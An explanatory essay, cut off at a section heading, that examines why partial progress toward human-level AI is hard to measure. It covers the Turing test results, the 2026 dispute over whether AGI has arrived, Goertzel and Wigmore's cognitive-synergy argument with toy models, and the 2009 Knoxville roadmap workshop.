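# Why partial progress toward human-level AI is hard to measure, and whether cognitive synergy explains it

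## Why the finish is easier to test than the halfway point

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. It was the goal of the field's founders in the 1950s. Researchers can name tests that a finished AGI ought to pass, but they still have no accepted test that would show a system is a quarter or half of the way there. They disagree about whether the problem is the tests or the nature of general intelligence.

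Human-level AI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, meaning a system built or tuned for one task or a small family of tasks. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives two IBM machines as examples. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it would have needed substantial reprogramming to work on any other problem. Watson beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy in early 2011, but it got a question about Chicago's airports wrong that any American frequent flier could have answered. Moving Watson to insurance or call-center work would have required new programming and people to score the relevant data by hand. The paper compares this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, a human chess champion can also use language,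 plan and pick up a new game in an afternoon.

AGI researchers say that someone has gamed a test when a system passes it by a method that does not bring AGI closer. This need not involve dishonesty. With Deep Blue, IBM's engineers built the chess computer they set out to build. The problem is construct validity, psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. Chess measures a much narrower ability in Deep Blue than the broad one it measures in people.

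Passing an end test would show that a system has reached human-level AGI, while an intermediate test would show how far it has come before that point. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) compare the two in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* Ben Goertzel was then building an AGI system called OpenCog, and he and Jared Wigmore saw "some fairly obvious candidates" for an end test. These included the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges over text chat that it is human, the same test over video, and the Robot College Student test, in which a robot has to earn a university degree under the same marking as everyone else. Researchers disagreed about which was best but broadly accepted that goals of this kind made sense.

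Goertzel and Wigmore knew of no comparable test for being 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way to human-level AI. They listed some candidates: going into an average American house and working out how to make coffee (Steve Wozniak's "coffee test"), answering questions about a story, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. Each task struck some researchers as central to the problem and out of reach for any system not already far along, while others thought a clever special-purpose program could do it. Goertzel and Wigmore thought the only way to find out was for a lot of people to try very hard for a long time. Three years later, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) again concluded that measures of full human-level AI "may be relatively straightforward", while measures of partial progress remained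 "controversial and problematic".

Human-level AI is easier to test for than partial progress toward it, partly because testers can compare a machine directly with people. Nothing in nature is uncontroversially half a general intelligence. A small child is perhaps the closest example, but a machine that understands objects as well as a toddler and does algebra as well as a physicist doesn't match any stage of childhood.

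### A machine at one of the finish lines

Machines have since passed the Turing test, one of the obvious candidates for the finish, so we can check whether it really was easier to test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used the form of the test that most scholars regard as standard. An interrogator exchanged text messages for five minutes with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, and then judged which was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. If interrogators cannot tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine about half the time.

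Some of the language models received only background facts and a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could catch a weak machine. A later round used 15-minute games.

| Machine | Instructions | Length of game | Interrogators picked it as the human |
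|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

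With the persona, then, interrogators preferred GPT-4.5 to a real person nearly three times in four. (People often quote five minutes and 70 percent as Turing's own pass mark. Those figures, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, belong to a separate prediction he made about machines around the year 2000.)

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted in *Cultural Competence in Context* that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, a language with less training data and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Their score is the number right minus the number wrong, divided by all games, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. They scored 0.03. With so few games, a true score of up to about a third would also fit the data, so ChatGPT passed, but by a rather lenient standard. In speech, however, judges in *Human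 or Machine?* (2026) took no system's replies for human more than 38 percent of the time, while they recognized human speakers as human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

It is less clear what the text version measures than whether machines pass it. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study made small talk in 61 percent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. One of the most reliable signs of a human was not knowing something that any AI would know, so a machine has to hide part of what it can do to pass. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than measuring intelligence directly. It is even worse at measuring partial progress. ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, and GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, score about the same, though nobody thinks they are equally close to AGI.

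### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026, Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by four academics who think it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that current language models have met the lower two, and that we ask no more than that of a person. They do not rest their case on an end test. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that any exact threshold is arbitrary and that "no single test is definitive".

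In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They say the term used to mean robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that a collection of benchmark scores is not evidence of this. They also consider the Turing test easy to game, citing Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose makers claimed it had passed after it exploited conversational tricks and inexpert judges. Jones and Bergen's design partly answers these objections, since their interrogators did recognize ELIZA as a machine and each machine had to beat a real person rather than merely seem plausible, but it does not address the complaint that the test measures the wrong thing.

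Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects behavior as evidence of intelligence. We know that language models produce their output by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains what they do without supposing they are intelligent. In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made the related point that a large enough look-up table could in principle return all the right answers, yet no one would call it intelligent. His example shows that output alone cannot define intelligence. But Vannacci's condition, that the behavior have no such mechanical explanation, seems too strong. Engineers can give some explanation of this kind for any machine they build, so no machine could meet the condition, however well it performed. If neuroscience were complete, humans might fail it too.

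Much of this is disagreement about what "AGI" means. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition he checked, the claim held only under the one based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on whether AI replaces workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the tally is illustrative, but the pattern fits the dispute in Nature.

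Recent statements by industry leaders also fit this pattern. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither named a definition or a test. Earlier in the year, Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He gave no scale for that figure, which is the sort that Goertzel and Wigmore did not know how to measure.

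The 2011 contrast is therefore only partly right. An end test is easier to propose and to run than a halfway test. But the broad agreement that Goertzel and Wigmore described existed when no machine was close to any of the goals, and it ended after the first success.

### One ability or many

Being halfway to human-level AI makes most sense if intelligence is a single quantity. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that human intelligence roughly is, and he called the quantity g, for general intelligence. In the simplest version of his idea, a person's score on a test is λ × g + e, where g is the person's general intelligence, λ is a fixed number for how heavily the test draws on g, and e is whatever is peculiar to that person on that test. If the scores are on a common scale and the e terms are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their λs, so tests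 with λs of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. The general factor is thus a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation the tests share.

A short IQ test can give information about abilities it doesn't measure because people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, a finding called the positive manifold. Someone good at vocabulary, for example, is more likely than not to be above average at puzzles with shapes. Theorists disagree about the cause of this correlation, and it need not hold for machines. In the discussion below Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, Goertzel wrote that people who solve verbal analogies well tend to have many other useful abilities, while the programs that solved them reasonably well at the time had none.

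A profile is jagged when it contains both very high and very low scores. People are uneven too, as Adams and colleagues pointed out, but language models can be uneven in ways no one would expect of a person. When GPT-4.5 was told what persona to play, it passed as human more often than real humans did. When it was told only to seem human, it won 36 percent of its games and was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. It was very good at playing a part but had trouble working out which part to play. Such weaknesses can be easy to fix. Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own role instructions, and it passed with them, though it was also a newer model and either difference might explain the change. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, conclude that there is "no single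 ladder that humans and machines are climbing". If that is right, "halfway" has no meaning until someone decides which abilities count and how much weight each gets.

### Five explanations for the missing midpoint

The events of 2026 leave little doubt that partial progress is hard to measure partly because there is no agreed definition of human-level AI. But the lack of a definition also affects end tests, so it cannot fully explain why intermediate tests are worse.

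Gaming may be a bigger problem for tests of partial progress. A reader of the 2011 essay suggested the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text, as a test that nobody could game. Goertzel answered that small gains would come from tweaking existing compressors and that a dramatic gain would be extremely hard. There might be no intermediate gain that a partly built human-level AI could achieve.

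The obvious remedy for gaming is to use many tasks at once, but the weights given to those tasks are arbitrary. Suppose one system scores 90 on language and 30 on physical tasks, and another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the first leads by 60 to 55. If physical tasks count double, the second leads by about 57 to 50. Goertzel made the general point in the same discussion that changing the weights changes which system ranks first.

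All-or-nothing scoring can hide real progress. Suppose a task has ten steps, any error means failure, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right half the time completes about one attempt in a thousand. At 80 percent per step it completes 11 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent it completes 90 percent. Someone who counts only completed tasks will see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though accuracy on each step rose steadily.

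The remaining possible explanation, which Goertzel and Wigmore favored and called cognitive synergy, is that the parts of intelligence depend on one another, and perhaps most of them do little until the others are in place. People could in principle agree on a definition, close off the tricks, defend a set of weights and give partial credit. But if the parts depend on one another strongly enough, a half-built general intelligence would still do badly on the improved test, because it would be bad at nearly everything.

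## The 2011 argument from cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore's system, OpenCog, was designed to have several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and past events, each with its own learning process. A team can only build such a system piece by piece, so the two had a practical reason to ask how well it should perform with some pieces missing. They thought it would perform very badly, and that this might explain why nobody had found a good test of partial progress.

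### How the argument runs

They start by observing that a small change in how engineers build a complex system can greatly change what it does. They call a high-level property "tricky" if its existence depends sensitively on the details of the underlying system, and they suggest that general intelligence is tricky for any machine with limited computing power. The limit matters because a machine with unlimited computing power could, in principle, be intelligent simply by trying every possibility. A real machine has to skip most possibilities, and the methods it uses to do so may have to suit one another closely.

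They attribute this trickiness to cognitive synergy. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel et al., 2011) defines it as "proactive and mutually-assistive feedback" between cognitive processes that serve different types of memory. The processes need help because the number of possibilities they face grows explosively. A reasoning program that can draw any of ten inferences at each step has ten billion possible chains of ten steps, so it needs guidance about which ones to explore.

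In OpenCog, several other processes were meant to do this. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012), an overview of the design behind the software, describes one process that rates how important each item in memory is at the moment and another that searches past chains of reasoning for useful analogies. When neither gives enough guidance, a third evolves small programs that pick out what certain items have in common. This third process also faces a combinatorial explosion, because the number of possible programs rises very fast with their length. It relies on reasoning to carry over lessons from earlier problems.

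Suppose human-level AGI needs ten critical components. Goertzel and Wigmore imagine that a system with eight of them would be dramatically impaired, and that one with six or seven might hardly be able to do anything. The number ten is only an example, and their concern is how steeply performance falls when something is missing. They write that no theorist has drawn up a list of ten, and that another route to AGI may have seven components, where having only five would be crippling. They think the same could hold for a system with no separate parts, only quantities that vary continuously.

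To reach a conclusion about tests, they need a stronger supposition, which they call tricky cognitive synergy, because a system that does poorly on a test still gets a score. They suppose that for any given task, some system much simpler than any six of the ten components does the task much better than those six do. Two possibilities would make this plausible. Components that have to work together may be harder to create than components for simpler systems, and they may also have to be more complicated, because each must handle the others as well as its own problems. Their evidence is that, in the team's experience, fitting a process to work closely with the rest of OpenCog usually took more effort than preparing a similar process to run alone.

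In an example from Goertzel's overview, a teacher asks a robot in a preschool to use blocks to build something she hasn't seen before. After a few false starts, the robot builds a "car man", with four wheels, a torso and a head. Goertzel works through how a finished system would do this and finds that it would use nearly every process in the design. He adds that one could make a narrow program for these particular activities much more simply.

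If this argument is right, a special-purpose program will beat a part-built AGI on any intermediate test, and partial progress is hard to measure because of the nature of AGI rather than researchers' lack of imagination. Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they have proved none of this, and they hope a later science of AGI will supply the theorems.

The two conditions don't fully support the supposition, however. Even if synergetic components are complicated and take a lot of resources, a good simple program may not exist for every task. Earlier in the same essay, they say that nobody can tell which of the proposed tests, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, narrow methods could pass. Their best defense is that the simple program only has to beat six components that can hardly do anything, even if it can't pass the test itself, and the steeper the loss, the easier that is.

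### A toy model with ten parts

Comparing three systems with made-up numbers helps to separate the premises. In the first, each missing component multiplies performance by 0.3, so a system lacking *k* components scores 0.3 to the power *k*. In the second, each component adds ten points regardless of which others are present. The third is a special-purpose program that always scores 60 percent.

| Components in place | Synergetic system | Additive system | Special-purpose program |
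|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 9 | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| 8 | 9% | 80% | 60% |
| 7 | 2.7% | 70% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 50% | 60% |

The special-purpose program outscores the synergetic system until the tenth and last component is added, so a funder who looked only at scores would back the program until then. The additive system matches the program at six components and outscores it from the seventh on, so its builders would be able to show better scores than the program's for most of the second half of the project.

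A steep loss alone does not make the test useless. Without the special-purpose program, the synergetic system still scores 0.8, 2.7, 9 and then 30. These scores are low, but they are in the right order, and each new component more than triples the score. With enough easy questions, testers could track the progress quite well.

An easily built special-purpose rival isn't enough for the argument either. If that program scores 95 percent instead of 60, it beats the additive system until the very end of the system's development, so the test can't show which of two unknown systems is closer to AGI. But a team that knows it hasn't gamed the test can still track its own progress, because its score rises by ten points with each component. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore need both the steep loss, which makes a team's own scores uninformative, and the rival, which makes comparisons between systems misleading.

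Their argument also works only if each practical test has a simple program that does well on it. If one test had no such program, researchers could use that test and ignore the rest.

### What the formal model adds

The 2011 essay does not define cognitive synergy mathematically. Goertzel (2018) tries to provide such a definition in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*. He represents a mind as a large network of items in memory, and each cognitive process as the set of changes that process can make to the network. Each state of the network fulfills the mind's goals to some degree.

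The central idea is that a process can get stuck, meaning it has found no move that can be confidently expected to bring the mind noticeably closer to its goals. For each pattern the process might produce, Goertzel multiplies four quantities: how far the pattern would advance the goals, how likely the process is to produce it, and the amount of evidence for each of these two estimates. The highest product is the process's confidence in how to proceed, and its stuckness is one minus this confidence. If all four quantities were 0.9 for the best available pattern, confidence would be about 0.66 and stuckness 0.34.

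On this account, two processes have cognitive synergy if there are many situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. Goertzel turns this into an index by calculating how often this happens at different degrees of stuckness and taking a weighted average of those frequencies.

The index captures only part of what Goertzel means by cognitive synergy. A chess program and a speech recognizer that share a computer would score high on it, because each gets stuck on nearly every problem the other can handle. Yet neither can help the other in the middle of a task. Goertzel addresses such help in a separate conjecture, which says that synergetic processes will be similar enough to translate each other's half-finished work with little computation, but different enough not to fail in the same places.

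He expresses the benefit of such help as an inequality between costs. Suppose that a mind has concluded that Bob is nice and wants to work out whether Bob is helpful. It could get there by logical inference alone. Or it could translate what it knows into a form that an evolutionary learning process can use, let that process find the answer, and translate the answer back into logic. Synergy exists when the detour often costs much less than the direct route:

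cost of translating + cost of the other process's work + cost of translating back ≪ cost of going it alone

If inference alone took 100 units of computing time, each of the two translations took 5 and evolutionary learning took 20, the detour would take 30. A mind without evolutionary learning could still reach the answer, but it would need more than three times as much computing time. Whether it fails depends on how much it has available, which is why limited resources matter so much to the argument.

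Goertzel extends the definition to three processes by counting situations in which all but one are stuck. A system with only two of the three would then be stuck much more often than the complete system. This is the closest the model comes to the 2011 claim about missing components, but it doesn't produce a steep loss by itself. Suppose a mind has ten processes, and in each situation exactly one of them, with equal chances for all ten, can make progress. Removing one process leaves the mind stuck in a tenth of situations, and removing four leaves it stuck in four tenths. The loss is proportional to the number of processes removed, as in the additive system.

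The steep loss returns if a task is a chain of such situations and getting stuck in any of them means failure. On a task with ten independent steps, a mind with nine of the ten processes succeeds 35 percent of the time, one with eight succeeds 11 percent of the time, and one with six succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. These figures are close to those in the toy model, but here they result from the length of the task and all-or-nothing scoring. If an examiner gave credit for each step, the average scores would return to 90, 80 and 60 percent. Goertzel and Wigmore predict a collapse on long tasks when components are missing, but such a collapse is weak evidence for their explanation until someone has checked that it still appears with partial credit.

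Goertzel makes modest claims for the model. It contains three conjectures and no theorems about synergy, and he calls his application of it to OpenCog "hand-wavy". He doesn't show that general intelligence requires synergy, and he doesn't discuss tests or competing special-purpose systems. But he defines synergy in a way that someone could measure. In principle, a researcher could log when each process in a running system gets stuck and check whether another process gets it unstuck. In the 2012 overview, Goertzel wrote that his team had seen such synergies in practice "only in simple cases so far".

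### Many tasks, and tasks nobody announced

Most of the replies to the 2011 essay, in the comments below it and on an AGI mailing list, disputed the claim that any test would favor a special-purpose program. The first proposed exception was the Hutter Prize for text compression, but Goertzel doubted that intermediate progress on it was possible. He had the same doubt about the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, though entrants had made moderate progress by gaming the contest. He also said that nobody had analyzed either contest rigorously, so people had to rely on intuition.

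Large language models have since shown that there is a lot of room for progress between a tweaked compressor and a human-like mind, where Goertzel had suspected there might be none. A good predictor of text can be turned into a good compressor, and these models learn by predicting text. As they got better at prediction, they also became more useful for many other tasks. The prize may still be a poor test, since its rules restrict computing time and count the size of the program. Someone who thinks that language models are a dead end could reply that this progress was gaming the test on a large scale.

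Russell Wallace, on the mailing list, thought the essay's title had a simple answer: "Because of the G." An AGI is by definition an attempt to do well at many different tasks, so we can infer little about what else a system can do from its success on one test. He proposed a compound test of many tasks. Tim Tyler suggested letting a machine generate the tasks.

Besides the problem of weights, Goertzel objected that a collection of specialized programs, one per task, would have a higher average score than an AGI until the AGI was rather advanced. This objection only partly succeeds, because tricky cognitive synergy implies that a simple program can rival a part-built AGI on each task, not that one simple program can rival it on all of them. A test of a thousand tasks could require up to a thousand programs, and as programs are added, the collection eventually stops being simpler than the part-built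 AGI. Its makers must also know what the tasks will be in order to include the right programs.

Scoring systems on how well they learn, rather than how well they perform, doesn't remove the difficulty if the tasks are known. Goertzel pointed out that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it a little at a time, as though it were learning.

He did accept that a different kind of test had promise. The examiners would collect many qualitatively different tasks, keep them secret from the competitors, and watch the systems learn to perform them. He wrote that this, done right, would "perhaps avoid gaming" by narrow systems and collections of such systems. Researchers have since built tests roughly like this, using puzzles and games that the systems have not seen before.

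This is a large concession, because Goertzel and Wigmore had concluded that a simpler program would win on *any* test. Nobody can prepare the simpler program for unannounced tasks, so only the steep loss is left. Goertzel relied on that loss when he predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of internal completeness. Their capabilities would then make a large jump, followed by steady progress. He called the jump the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

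An anonymous commenter replied that no problem is completely new, since a system can sort every problem into some abstract category and use techniques it already has. If so, builders could measure progress by counting the narrow tasks that a system can do without anyone having worked on those tasks directly. At first, any solution would count, even an imperfect one. This measure is sensible for people who know how the system got its abilities, but it doesn't help a skeptic who can see only the results.

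### Loosemore's rougher landscape

Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher who had long argued that intelligence is a complex-systems problem, thought Goertzel and Wigmore had understated the difficulty. He described two spaces, one in which each point is a complete choice of mechanisms for a mind, and another in which each point is a way of behaving. Builders would like the mapping between them to be smooth, so that a small change in mechanisms is always enough to make a mind slightly better. Loosemore believed that the mapping isn't smooth in many regions, and that a small improvement in behavior may require a massive change in mechanisms that is perhaps impossible to find.

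A combination lock is an extreme case of partial progress being hard to measure. With nine of its ten digits right, it stays shut just as it would with none right, so trying to improve a guess gradually doesn't work. Loosemore expected that AGI teams would similarly tune their systems, stop making progress, and not know why.

Goertzel agreed that there was trickiness inside OpenCog's modules as well as between them, but he thought careful design could overcome it. Loosemore preferred to stay as close as possible to human psychology. He thought evolution had found a fairly smooth region by trial and error, and that engineers could benefit by starting there.

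Loosemore's version doesn't need separable components, so it would also apply to systems such as neural networks, in which engineers can't point to ten parts. It also gives a different reason to doubt progress measures. A test might measure a system's present abilities accurately without showing how much work remains, because two systems that behave equally well can be at very different distances from a human-level design.

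Loosemore suggested asking for a developmental history. If someone claimed to have a machine that could make coffee in a strange kitchen, he would be interested only if the same machine had a record of learning its way up to that skill. This would rule out a system whose engineers wrote the skill in at the end, but Goertzel noted that it would not rule out one they had programmed to fake such a history.

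### A failing project looks the same

Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that builders "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". Two-thirds of an AGI may be of as little use as two-thirds of a human brain, so a team with unimpressive results may still be on the right path. But a team on the wrong path will also have unimpressive results, and can explain them the same way.

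Suppose that at the 60 percent stage, nine in ten sound projects have nothing impressive to show, compared with 99 in 100 unsound ones. An observer who started with even odds and saw nothing impressive should lower the chance that the project is sound only from 50 to about 48 percent. An impressive result should raise it to 91 percent. So if Goertzel and Wigmore are right, a lack of results is a poor reason to give up on a project. But any reason to believe in the project has to come from something else, such as the quality of the theory behind the design.

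They anticipated the suspicion that they were making excuses. They wrote that, as engineers, they would love to have a rigorous test, both to persuade skeptics and funders and for their own information, and that they would celebrate if somebody found one. There is no reason to doubt this, but it concerns only their motives, and the problem would remain even if those were perfect.

Goertzel gave a better answer in the comments. He said that progress within a given approach can be measured in a way that makes sense to people who have confidence in that approach. It is hard to measure progress purely from a system's accomplishments, without any knowledge of its internals or faith in its principles. A team can therefore check whether it is carrying out its plan, but a team with a bad plan could also complete every step on schedule.

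In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed developing a single architecture for six kinds of application at once, including game characters, mobile robots, genomics and theorem proving. They stressed how hard it is to estimate times for such a project, but projected that it could reach human-level AGI in a decade or less. The decade ended in 2024, and in 2026 Goertzel still described the system he was working with as not yet an AGI. A critic might conclude that the approach doesn't work, while a supporter might say that a few components are still missing. If the 2011 argument is right, the two cases would look much the same to an outsider.

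### Goertzel's own measures

Goertzel looked for measures of partial progress both before and after he argued that they might be impossible. In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), he proposed two. In the Online School Tests, an AGI would try to succeed in existing online courses. The AGI Preschool Tests were for less mature systems that control a robot or a figure in a virtual world. These tests drew on the idea that people have multiple intelligences, and on new ideas about testing how a system learns.

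By 2012 he had worked out why a 50 percent score on an end test can't simply be treated as halfway to passing it. Fooling 50 percent of the judges in a Turing test is too easy to count as halfway, while passing 50 percent of university classes is too hard, because a machine that could do that would almost surely be very close to the goal.

He instead offered a list of 14 areas of competence, from perception and memory to social interaction, with sample tasks suitable for a preschool. A system that did well in a quarter of the areas would have a reasonable claim to "interesting AGI progress". Doing well in half would be very substantial progress, and a system that did well in 90 percent would be "almost there". He considered this test better than nothing for a team that understood its own system, but not rigorous or impossible to game.

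These percentages are hard to reconcile with the ten-component account, though they don't strictly contradict it, because areas of competence are not components. If a system with six or seven components can hardly do anything, it will not do well in half the areas. It should go from doing well in almost none of them to doing well in almost all of them as the last few components are added. A scale with useful marks at 25 and 50 percent makes more sense if ability increases more gradually than that.

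*A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014) introduced the APIQ, a measure that addresses the grab-bag problem more directly. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one piece of software can make of another. Goertzel and Yu proposed an API whose requests cover the key aspects of human-like intelligence, whatever methods a system uses to answer them. The APIQ measures how well a system fulfills these requests using a compact set of representations and algorithms. A grab-bag of separate programs might answer every request and still get a low APIQ, because it needs new representations and algorithms for each one. Measuring APIQ therefore requires inspecting a system's internals and deciding what counts as compact. Goertzel and Yu described the measure as qualitative, though quantifiable in principle.

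### Adding one mechanism at a time

By 2026 Goertzel was working with Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, and his advice on intermediate results had changed a good deal. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, an essay he wrote the week after that year's AGI conference, describes OmegaClaw, a system that combines large language models with a Hyperon knowledge store for longer-term memory and reasoning. He had met many people at the conference who were asking teams of AI agents to turn dozens of research papers into one AGI program all at once. He thought this would leave them with far too many things to adjust together.

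Goertzel's alternative is to start with a working system, measure it, add one mechanism, and measure it again under matched conditions. The team tunes the new mechanism until it is worth keeping or is clearly less promising than it looked, then moves on to the next. Goertzel doesn't want a single AGI score, so the measurements form a profile that includes breadth, learning, transfer of skills to new settings, and cost. He gives the weakest abilities at least as much weight as the average.

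He himself raises the objection that performance may jump only when all 20 key mechanisms work together. He replies that a good new component should still help on many measures, even if it hurts on some and its full benefit comes later. For example, a mechanism for slow, deliberate reasoning should make a system much better at hard problems and perhaps slightly worse where a quick reaction is best. He also expects that several components will occasionally start working well together and suddenly produce a boost that no smaller set of them could have produced.

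This is much closer to the additive system than to the one he and Wigmore described in 2011, in which the first six or seven components might do hardly anything. Part of the difference may be that OmegaClaw contains a language model that can already do a lot, whereas OpenCog's builders started from very little. Even so, a team that can see that most components help has much less need of the 2011 argument to excuse poor intermediate results.

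He has also changed the role of the special-purpose program. For each test, his team plans to train several narrow systems to do as well as they can. The team can use their scores to check whether the test is too easy or has a shortcut, and as a baseline for the general system. Once a narrow system is good enough, the general system may be allowed to call on it. He writes that the aim was always to recognize which specialist applies and to combine several of them, not to beat them at their own specialties. A partly built general system that can call on a narrow one need not score below it, but testers must then work out how much of the credit belongs to the general system.

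None of this shows that the plan works. Goertzel reports that his team did not yet have the tests it needed, and that he had tried and failed to think of simple, elegant ones. He also lists ways the plan could go wrong, including that the mechanisms might not produce synergy. Unlike in 2011, he says how a team would detect such failures.

### Predictions that someone could check

Goertzel's 2026 plan includes the most direct check. To study two mechanisms, testers run the system with neither, with each alone and with both. They then take the score with both, subtract the two scores with one, and add back the score with neither. The result is zero if the mechanisms' separate gains add up, and positive if the gain from both is larger than that sum. For the last two components in the toy model it is 100 − 30 − 30 + 9, or 49 points, against zero for the additive system. For the sixth and seventh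 components it is only about 1.3 points, so a team that runs this check early could miss a strong synergy. The long chain of independent steps would also give a positive result under all-or-nothing scoring, so testers have to give partial credit before they can attribute the result to synergy.

The second prediction of Goertzel's 2011 argument is that systems tested on varied tasks, with none announced in advance, will score very poorly for a long time, then jump, then improve steadily. The jump should come when builders complete a set of interacting mechanisms, and it should appear across many kinds of task at about the same time. If scores instead rise gradually from early on, or if different abilities improve sharply years apart, that would be evidence against his account of the missing midpoint.

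Tricky cognitive synergy also implies that for every intermediate test, someone can write a simpler program that beats every partly built AGI. A few cases where specialized programs win prove little, because the claim covers all tests. A single test would refute it if a partly built AGI outperformed every specialized program that people had seriously tried to build for that test.

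## The 2009 roadmap workshop and what became of its milestones

Two years before Goertzel and Wigmore published their essay, Goertzel and other AGI researchers tried to agree on intermediate tests. They met in October 2009 at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a roadmap to human-level AI, and twelve of them published the outcome in 2012 (Adams et al.). The twelve worked at IBM, at universities in the United States, Germany and China, and at small private organizations. AGI researchers at the time favored very different designs, and the twelve thought the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

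The workshop participants took their final goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, who had proposed in 2005 that machines should be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay. In his lectures, Nilsson illustrated this "employment test" with jobs including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. Counting the jobs that machines can do seems to supply the missing percentage of progress, but the count would also rise if engineers built a separate machine for each job. Nilsson therefore added that researchers should start with a general system that has minimal built-in abilities and can learn any of these jobs. Such a system might make substantial progress toward human-level AI before it was employable in any of them.

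### Twelve requirements and two challenges

The group borrowed from Laird and Wray, two researchers who design cognitive architectures (general blueprints for a mind), to describe what lies between the start and the finish. In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010), Laird and Wray listed eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. From these they derived twelve requirements, which they thought were necessary but probably not sufficient.

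The eight characteristics roughly describe ordinary life. The world contains many kinds of objects that affect one another, it changes, and it has regularities on several time scales. Other agents affect how well the agent performs. Tasks can be complex and new, and the interactions between agent, environment and task are limited. The agent has limited computing power and exists for a long time. Adams and colleagues added that the environment must be open, so that a system can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events.

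The first requirement is that a system can take on new tasks without being reprogrammed, which excludes Watson. Most of the others concern knowledge. A system must use symbols, draw on large and varied bodies of knowledge, hold beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive, and have some knowledge of its own thinking. It must also be able to deliberate briefly or at length, and learn in many ways while it works. Laird and Wray had asked for a structure that stays fixed across tasks. The Knoxville group relaxed this and let a system change its own structure, even dramatically, as long as no programmer makes the changes.

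Laird and Wray saw two challenges in using their lists. The workshop took up the first, which was to find tasks that exercise every requirement at once. If a task exercises only some of the requirements, a system can do well on it without the abilities the others call for, which is how a chess program can beat a world champion.

The other challenge was that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing what it already has. The workshop left this to individual research teams, although it bears more directly on partial progress. Suppose two architectures each meet six of the twelve requirements, but only one can be extended to meet the remaining six. The builders of the other would have to start again, yet a test of what the systems can do today would score them equally. This problem would arise even if every part worked well alone,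 so it is separate from cognitive synergy. It is closer to Loosemore's worry that equally capable systems can be at very different distances from the goal.

### Fourteen areas of competence, in no order

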